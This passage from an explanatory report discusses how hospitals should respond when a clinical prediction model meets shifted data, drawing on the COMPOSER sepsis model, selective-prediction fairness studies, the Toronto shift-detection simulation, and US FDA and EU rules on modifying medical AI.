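According to its documentation on Hugging Face, the network was instead trained on 200 scans from the 2018 edition. If so, at most 200 of the 1,251 scans overlap, and none do if the 2021 edition contains no scans from the 2018 edition. Any overlap would make the network look better than it would at a new hospital. If the overlapping scans came from only some institutions, they could also explain part of the difference between institutions.

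### COMPOSER and "indeterminate" patients

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis (organ failure caused by infection) 4 to 48 hours ahead and can withhold its prediction. COMPOSER updates its prediction every hour from 40 clinical variables. Before each prediction, it compares the patient's representation with two stored sets of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it computes the share of examples that fit the set no better than the new patient does. If this share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk.

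Shashikumar and colleagues trained the model at the University of California San Diego and tested it at one outside health system, Emory. They had set the alarm thresholds to catch 80% of the hours before sepsis in the training data.

| | San Diego, intensive care | Emory, intensive care | San Diego, emergency | Emory, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.953 | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.938 |
| Sensitivity per hour | 80.1% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
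| Sensitivity per patient | 91.6% | 91.3% | 95.6% | 90.5% |
| Correct alarms | 38.0% | 24.3% | 20.1% | 13.4% |

Ranking held up well at Emory, but the emergency departments there missed more septic patients. Fewer alarms were correct, partly because sepsis was rarer.

In the intensive-care groups, COMPOSER withheld 25% to 28% of predictions for hours when sepsis was not approaching and 12% to 14% for hours before sepsis. In the emergency departments, it withheld 14% to 16% and 7% to 10%, respectively. The lower rate before sepsis is partly deliberate, because the developers chose the stored examples to avoid missing sepsis. The ranges are narrow even though they include Emory, so the withholding rate gave little sign of the drop in sensitivity in Emory's emergency departments.

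In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. The difference can't all be attributed to withholding predictions, because the two models also processed the inputs differently. The figures for the ordinary network are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that 23% of its alarms were correct, but with sepsis in 3% of hours and a specificity of 67%, at most 9% could be. The specificity and the share of correct alarms may have been calculated over different sets of hours.

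UC San Diego later put COMPOSER into use in two of its own emergency departments. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared the 705 days before the launch with the 145 days after it. After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 11.4% expected from the earlier trend, an estimated reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5). The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and because the study wasn't randomised, other changes could have contributed. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of withholding predictions, because no patients received alerts from a version that always made one.

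The newest version, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), adds a second check when a middling risk score leaves the prediction uncertain. A language model searches the patient's clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of similar illnesses. In 754 emergency visits, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 25% to 58%, and sensitivity stayed at 71%. Patients near the alarm threshold may still resemble the training data, so the second check doesn't replace a check for unfamiliar patients. Both deployments were in San Diego, and their results don't show how well COMPOSER would work in routine use at an outside hospital.

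### Lost benefit and extra work

If COMPOSER's alerts do save lives, a patient whose prediction it wrongly withholds may lose that benefit. But COMPOSER makes repeated predictions during a stay, and Shashikumar and colleagues found that in the median patient group, it withheld every prediction in the hours before sepsis for only 1.1% of septic patients. If a model predicts only once, at admission, a patient whose prediction is withheld would have no later chance of an alert.

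Withholding can also leave staff handling indeterminate cases instead of false alarms. A 20-bed intensive care unit has 480 patient-hours a day. At Emory's rates, the ordinary network would raise about 142 false alarms a day and COMPOSER about 21. But if COMPOSER withholds a quarter of its predictions, 120 of those hours are indeterminate. If the unit sent staff a notice for each one, they would be interrupted about 141 times a day, almost as often as with the ordinary network. H could avoid most of these interruptions by combining consecutive hours into one notice, or by showing the status in the patient's record without an alarm.

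### Which patients lose their predictions

Withholding predictions may affect some groups much more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so some people get decisions made with AI support and others don't. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that withholding low-confidence predictions disproportionately affects small subgroups.

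The remaining predictions can also be less accurate for those groups. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of 900 majority patients and 30% of 100 minority patients. H withholds 90 predictions for majority patients, 45 of them wrong, and 30 for minority patients, 10 of them wrong. The overall error rate falls from 12% to 7.4%. It falls from 10% to 5.6% for the majority, but only from 30% to 28.6% for the minority, and 30% of minority patients no longer get a prediction.

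Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. They withheld low-confidence predictions on five datasets, including one of chest X-rays in which the model had to recognise fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

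As Jones and colleagues withheld more predictions, average accuracy rose on every dataset. On the X-rays, accuracy for the worst-off group rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On a dataset of photographs, that group's accuracy fell steadily because the model was more confident when it was wrong about the group than when it was right. On a text dataset, withholding half of all predictions raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

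Jones and colleagues withheld predictions based on the model's confidence, and distance-based scores may behave differently. In intensive-care tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, distance-based scores failed to flag patients outside the training age group, so these patients would still have received predictions, with no warning. If a score reacts to missing tests, using it could instead mean withholding predictions from patients whose doctors order fewer tests.

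H should therefore measure coverage separately for each group from the first day, and selective risk once outcomes arrive. Before releasing the model, the federation can also train it to have similar accuracy across groups. When Jones and colleagues trained models this way, withholding improved accuracy for every group. The training required group labels, which hospitals may not have recorded.

### Refusing one patient or the whole hospital

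Withholding predictions from individual patients works when the model's errors are concentrated in patients a detector can find. It does little against a concept shift that affects everyone. The table compares the two situations for 1,000 patients, using the detector from the first example. It assumes that doctors follow every prediction they see and are wrong for 15% of patients when they don't see a prediction. In the concept-shift column, the model is wrong for 20% of patients, whether or not they look familiar.

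| | Errors with 100 unfamiliar patients | Errors under concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Show every prediction | 130 | 200 |
| Withhold 89 predictions | 121 | 196 |
| Switch the model off | 150 | 150 |

With 100 unfamiliar patients, switching the model off would cause 20 more errors than showing every prediction. Under concept shift, switching it off would prevent 50 errors, while withholding predictions for individual patients would prevent only about four. H can't tell from its inputs which case it is in, so a low withholding rate is not a reason to switch the model on.

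H can also withhold predictions for a whole category, such as children, pregnant patients or scans from a new machine. This rule is easier to explain than a score, and it doesn't depend on a detector that may miss half of the patients in that category. It suits groups that the federation is known to have excluded.

Withholding predictions from whole hospitals also affects some hospitals more than others. Small hospitals gained most from federation in the Brazilian study, but they also have the fewest outcomes to show that a model works, so a strict rule could exclude the hospitals that need it most. H can reduce this risk by running the model without showing its predictions while outcomes accumulate. Before San Diego launched COMPOSER, physicians similarly reviewed its hidden output and the developers adjusted the model.

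### What clinicians see

When a model withholds a prediction, staff can easily mistake the missing score for a low risk. In San Diego, nurses received an alert only when the risk score exceeded the threshold, so an indeterminate patient presumably looked the same to them as a low-risk one. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that it wasn't obvious how staff should treat the two differently. They suggested dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, with a recommendation for each group, such as ordering more blood tests. They also cited a study in which users corrected more of a model's mistakes when they saw a message that a case was unusual.

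For the pneumonia model, the record could show "No prediction: no CRP result" or "No prediction: the model has not been tested in patients who have had a lung removed". The first message could include a prompt to order the test if it is clinically useful. Both should state that a missing prediction does not mean low risk. H should probably hide the number, because a doctor who sees "8%, unreliable" may still remember the 8%.

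The message should also name the fallback, which is normally the assessment H used before it had the model. In Physician's Weekly, one of COMPOSER's developers compared an "indeterminate" result to a physician who is unsure and waits for more data. Waiting is reasonable when a blood result is due within the hour, but a patient who may have sepsis needs the ordinary sepsis checks in the meantime. If H keeps the model off for everyone, staff should continue with those checks and see nothing from the model. If H withdraws a model that staff already use, it has to tell them first and make sure they can still do the assessment without it.

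## Choosing a response to a shift alarm

After a shift alarm, Hospital H could start fine-tuning at once, stop showing predictions, or only compare the model's predictions with local outcomes. The comparison is usually the right response. Fine-tuning requires the same outcomes that would show whether it is needed, and a rule that stops the model after every alarm would stop it at most hospitals.

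### The Toronto simulation

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-documented case for letting an alarm trigger retraining. The researchers used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network used 91 variables, such as laboratory tests and transfusions, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers trained it on admissions up to 2018, then replayed the 2019 and 2020 admissions as if the model were in use. They pooled the hospitals' records and did not use federated training.

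Their detector applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs, a combination they chose because it worked best on artificial shifts. On real data, it flagged patients from nursing homes and patients under 65, more strongly the younger they were, but it found no difference between women and men. It raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which measures heart damage. At another hospital, it did raise alarms when the number of BNP and D-dimer tests (used to look for heart failure and blood clots) fell, and AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. H should therefore ask its laboratory about ordering habits as well as equipment.

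Detection also depended on the length of the window. The detector found no shift when it analyzed the COVID-19 pandemic as a single period, but with a moving 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

### Academic and community hospitals

Five of the hospitals were academic and two were community hospitals. Models trained at the academic hospitals transferred to the community hospitals, but the detector found a shift when models trained at the community hospitals were used at the academic ones. MMD between two fixed sets of patients does not depend on their order. The result could still differ by direction because the detector compared model outputs, and each direction used a different model.

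Subasri and colleagues suggest that nursing-home admissions, which were more common at the community hospitals, may explain the shift. The academic hospitals also had 2.35 times as many admissions, so the community model may have transferred badly partly because it was trained on less data. A district hospital that receives a model from university hospitals is in the better position, although two community hospitals are weak evidence for a general rule.

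When the community model moved to academic hospitals, AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 while the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. Whether the shift harmed the model's performance for younger patients depends on the measure, so H has to choose its measure before looking at the results.

Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 at both types of hospital. Training on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals, but the 0.01 difference is well within the variation between runs and sites. Fine-tuning only the last layer helped at every hospital except one, where the model performed best when the researchers left one specific other hospital out of the training data. The two hospitals differed greatly in how many patients belonged to a diagnosis group made up mainly of people in palliative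 care, for whom the model worked worst.

As the model was fine-tuned on more community patients, its performance at the academic hospitals steadily worsened. If H fine-tunes the model, it should keep the result as a local copy, and the federation shouldn't merge H's weights into the shared model without first testing them at other hospitals.

### Triggered and scheduled updating

Subasri and colleagues then compared a model that never changed with models updated at fixed intervals or after an alarm. They report that updating after an alarm worked better than updating at fixed intervals, but the article's text gives no figure for the difference. They got the best results when they tested 1,000 admissions at a time, required a p-value below 0.01, updated every 120 days and trained on patients from the previous 60 days. Longer training caused forgetting and overfitting.

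The fixed schedules updated the model every 7 to 60 days. Triggered updating may therefore have done better partly because it updated less often, which a 120-day schedule could have matched. The researchers also tuned the alarm threshold, sample size and training window, apparently on the same 18 months of data they used to report the gains. Those 18 months allow only four or five updates at 120-day intervals.

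The article reports that triggered updating raised AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to chance. The same type of model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnosis groups listed in the article. The 0.44 figure may be a misprint, so the study is more reliable as evidence that updating helped than as a measure of how much it helped.

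Even a large gain wouldn't justify retraining straight after an alarm. The detector doesn't need outcomes, but retraining requires knowing which of the recent patients died. Once H has that information, it could first test the current model on the same patients, which takes one calculation. If the predictions are still accurate, H can keep the model and avoid the risk of forgetting.

Retraining can also make a model worse once staff act on its predictions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which retrained models did worse than the original in every scenario. The researchers recommended simulating the updating strategy at each site and recording when predictions influence decisions.

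For example, suppose a model flags 100 patients whose risk of death is 40%, and treatment after the alert halves that risk. The records then show 20 deaths. A model retrained on these records predicts a 20% risk for such patients, and if the alert threshold is 30%, it stops flagging them. Without the alert, the next 100 don't get the treatment, and 40 die. Hospital H doesn't have this problem while the model runs with its predictions hidden, so outcomes from that period are the fine-tuning data least distorted by treatment after alerts that it will ever have.

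### Stopping after an alarm

Some researchers prefer not to use a model at hospitals it doesn't suit. Cacciatore and colleagues built their suitability score for that purpose, and COMPOSER was designed to withhold predictions for unfamiliar patients. Stopping the model is quick, needs no outcome data, and returns patients to the care they had before the model was introduced. It makes most sense when a wrong prediction could cause serious harm before anyone noticed.

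However, the rule would stop the model in the wrong places if a group test triggered it automatically. Group tests flag almost any large hospital and some harmless changes, such as those in the 2026 chest-radiograph experiment. They miss a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, so the rule would leave the model on where it might do the most damage.

A narrower rule is easier to defend. H should stop the model at once if it finds a serious mapping error. If the alarm comes from a kind of patient that the federation is known to have excluded, H should stop the model at once for those patients but can keep using it for others.

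### Checking every hospital regardless of alarms

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals should replace external validation, which tests a model once on data from another site, with recurring local validation. The published letter, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), points out that external validation has become the deciding test before use because researchers rarely study whether deployed models are useful. On this view, H needs its own check even if no detector raises an alarm.

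*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) explains why a model's good results elsewhere don't establish how it will perform locally. Patients and measurement procedures differ between hospitals, and both change over time.

Small hospitals will find the advice hard to follow. At a hospital with 20 cases a year, the measured AUROC of a model whose true AUROC is 0.70 could rise or fall by about 0.16 from one year to the next by chance alone. Repeating the check every year wouldn't make each result more precise. The hospital could combine several years of results or pool its results with those of similar hospitals, though it would then notice a change later. Checks also become harder once the model is in use, because its alerts change the outcomes that the checks rely on.

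*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends a silent prospective run after testing the model on old local records and before showing its predictions to clinicians. The silent run also tests whether live data reach the model correctly, which can't be tested with old records. The amount of validation should depend on how widely the hospital will use the model and what happens when it is wrong, rather than being the same minimum for every model.

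A detector is still useful under this policy. H can check outcomes on a fixed schedule and bring the next check forward after an alarm. H can also use the alarm to decide which patients to look at first, for example those from nursing homes.

### Expected errors at Hospital H

Suppose Hospital H expects 6,000 patients with a cough next year. Without the model, its doctors are wrong about 15% of them. With the model, they are wrong about 10% if there is no harmful shift and 20% if there is one, assuming they follow every prediction they see. In the earlier example of a test that raised alarms at most hospitals, the probability of a serious concept shift was 31% after an alarm and 18% without one.

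H checks the model against the outcomes of the first 1,000 patients, then leaves it on if it makes fewer errors than the doctors and switches it off otherwise. With 1,000 patients, H would almost never confuse an error rate of 10% with one of 20%. The table includes the staff time for the check, counted as 10 errors.

| Choice | No harmful shift | Harmful shift | Expected after an alarm | Expected without an alarm |
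|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model all year, no check | 600 | 1,200 | 786 | 708 |
| Check with predictions visible | 610 | 960 | 719 | 673 |
| Check with predictions hidden | 660 | 910 | 738 | 705 |
| Withhold predictions all year | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Checking is the best choice in both of the last two columns, and the four choices rank in the same order in each. The alarm therefore does not change what H should do, which supports Youssef and colleagues. Checking with predictions visible is better than using the model unchecked whenever the probability of a harmful shift is above 4%.

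The choice between visible and hidden predictions is less stable because it depends on the model's error rate under a harmful shift, which H knows least about. If that rate were 30% instead of 20%, visible predictions would lead to about 162 errors in the first 1,000 patients after an alarm, compared with 150 for doctors alone, so H should hide them. Without an alarm, visible predictions would lead to about 136 errors, so H should show them. Hiding becomes better when the model's error rate under a harmful shift is above about 26% after an alarm, or 38% without one.

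A hidden first run seems worthwhile for a model that has never been in use at H. In the table, it leads to 19 more expected errors after an alarm than a visible run does, but it gives H outcomes that the model hasn't influenced and some protection if the guess of 20% is too optimistic.

If outcomes take more than a year to arrive, the check can't help this year's patients, so H has to choose between using the model and withholding it. By these figures, H should use the model unless the probability of a harmful shift is above 50% or the error rate under such a shift is above 26%.

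### Matching the response to the finding

An alarm usually leads to an investigation of its cause, and the cause should determine the response. The table is for the period when H does not yet have enough outcomes to measure performance well.

| Finding | First response | What to do once outcomes arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping error | Switch off, repair the data, repeat the tests | Check as planned |
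| Prevalence shift | Count the local outcome rate and consider a prevalence correction | Refit the intercept |
| Covariate shift within the training range | Leave the model unchanged | Check the groups that are more common at H |
| Covariate shift outside the training range | Withhold predictions for the unfamiliar group | Fine-tune if there are several hundred cases |
| Suspected concept shift | Hide predictions from everyone | Recalibrate, fine-tune or refuse the model |
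| Too few patients to tell | Rely on the federation's results for similar hospitals | Combine periods or hospitals |

H should look for mapping errors first, because they can imitate every other finding in the table.

Prevalence shift and concept shift are harder to separate. Clinicians' knowledge of local practice may be better evidence of concept shift than any test of the inputs. For example, if H knows that local doctors give antibiotics early, it already has a reason to doubt a prevalence correction.

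A covariate shift within the training range is the most common cause of harmless alarms, but such a shift can still raise the overall error rate, as in the earlier example of patients over 75. Before H has any outcomes of its own, it can ask the federation for results by age group.

When H has too few patients, it can use the lower end of the federation's prediction interval for a new hospital. If even that value is acceptable, a cautious launch is reasonable. Otherwise, H should keep the predictions hidden and set a date for the next decision, so that the pause doesn't become permanent by neglect.

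### Changing the model under US rules

The hospital can decide on its own to withhold predictions, and its staff can repair its data. It may need someone else's authorization to change the model if the model is a regulated medical device.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer agree on future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which followed a December 2024 version. The guidance isn't binding, but section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers these plans, is law.

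The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The plan lists each intended change, the methods and pass marks for testing it, and its risks and benefits. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, the August 2025 version still requires the plan to state whether changes are automatic or manual, and whether they apply everywhere or only locally.

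In the 2024 version, local changes are those that depend on the characteristics of a particular clinical site or patient, and the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify them. A federation could therefore include recalibration for outside hospitals in its plan. For example, the plan could allow a new intercept when a hospital has at least 50 cases and its observed outcomes clearly differ from the predictions. It could also require the hospital to restore the old intercept if the new one doesn't lower the Brier score on later patients.

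A plan could even let an alarm start an update automatically. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, but says they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. Fine-tuning the whole network would be harder to include in a plan than changing an intercept, because its results are harder to predict. The FDA also recommends testing on data from several sites that did not supply training data, which suits a shared model better than one adapted to a single hospital.

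If a change is outside the plan, or doesn't meet the plan's acceptance criteria, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation before using it. Selling a device that departs from its plan can lead to legal action. In a January 2025 webinar, FDA staff said that a plan applies only to the version of the device it was authorised with. If the federation later makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, it has to get the plan authorised again with the new version.

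All of this is written for manufacturers, so a federation of hospitals first has to decide which organisation will act as the manufacturer. If H fine-tunes an authorised model without the manufacturer, it can't rely on the manufacturer's plan to cover the change, and it should get regulatory advice before showing clinicians the new predictions.

### Changing the model under EU rules

In the European Union, a medical device that contains AI can fall under both medical-device law and the AI Act. Each has its own test for changes. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (June 2025), a set of questions and answers, is the official explanation of how the two fit together.

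Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* explains that a change doesn't count as one if the manufacturer planned it, described it in the technical documentation and had it assessed in the original conformity assessment. This resembles the American plan, and the same recalibration rule could serve for both. But OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* warns that a substantial modification under the AI Act doesn't automatically correspond to a significant change under medical-device law. A planned change could therefore need no new conformity assessment under the AI Act but still need approval as a change to the device.

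A hospital that changes the model on its own can also take on the manufacturer's duties. Article 16 of the Medical Devices Regulation applies the manufacturer's obligations to anyone who modifies a marketed device in a way that may affect its compliance. Article 25 of the AI Act treats a user who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. Fine-tuning all the weights on local patients could plausibly count as both kinds of modification, while an intercept change that the manufacturer planned and assessed is much less likely to.

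The AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to these devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date appears to apply to medical devices. Medical-device law already applies, so H can't wait until 2028 to find out who is responsible for a locally fine-tuned model.
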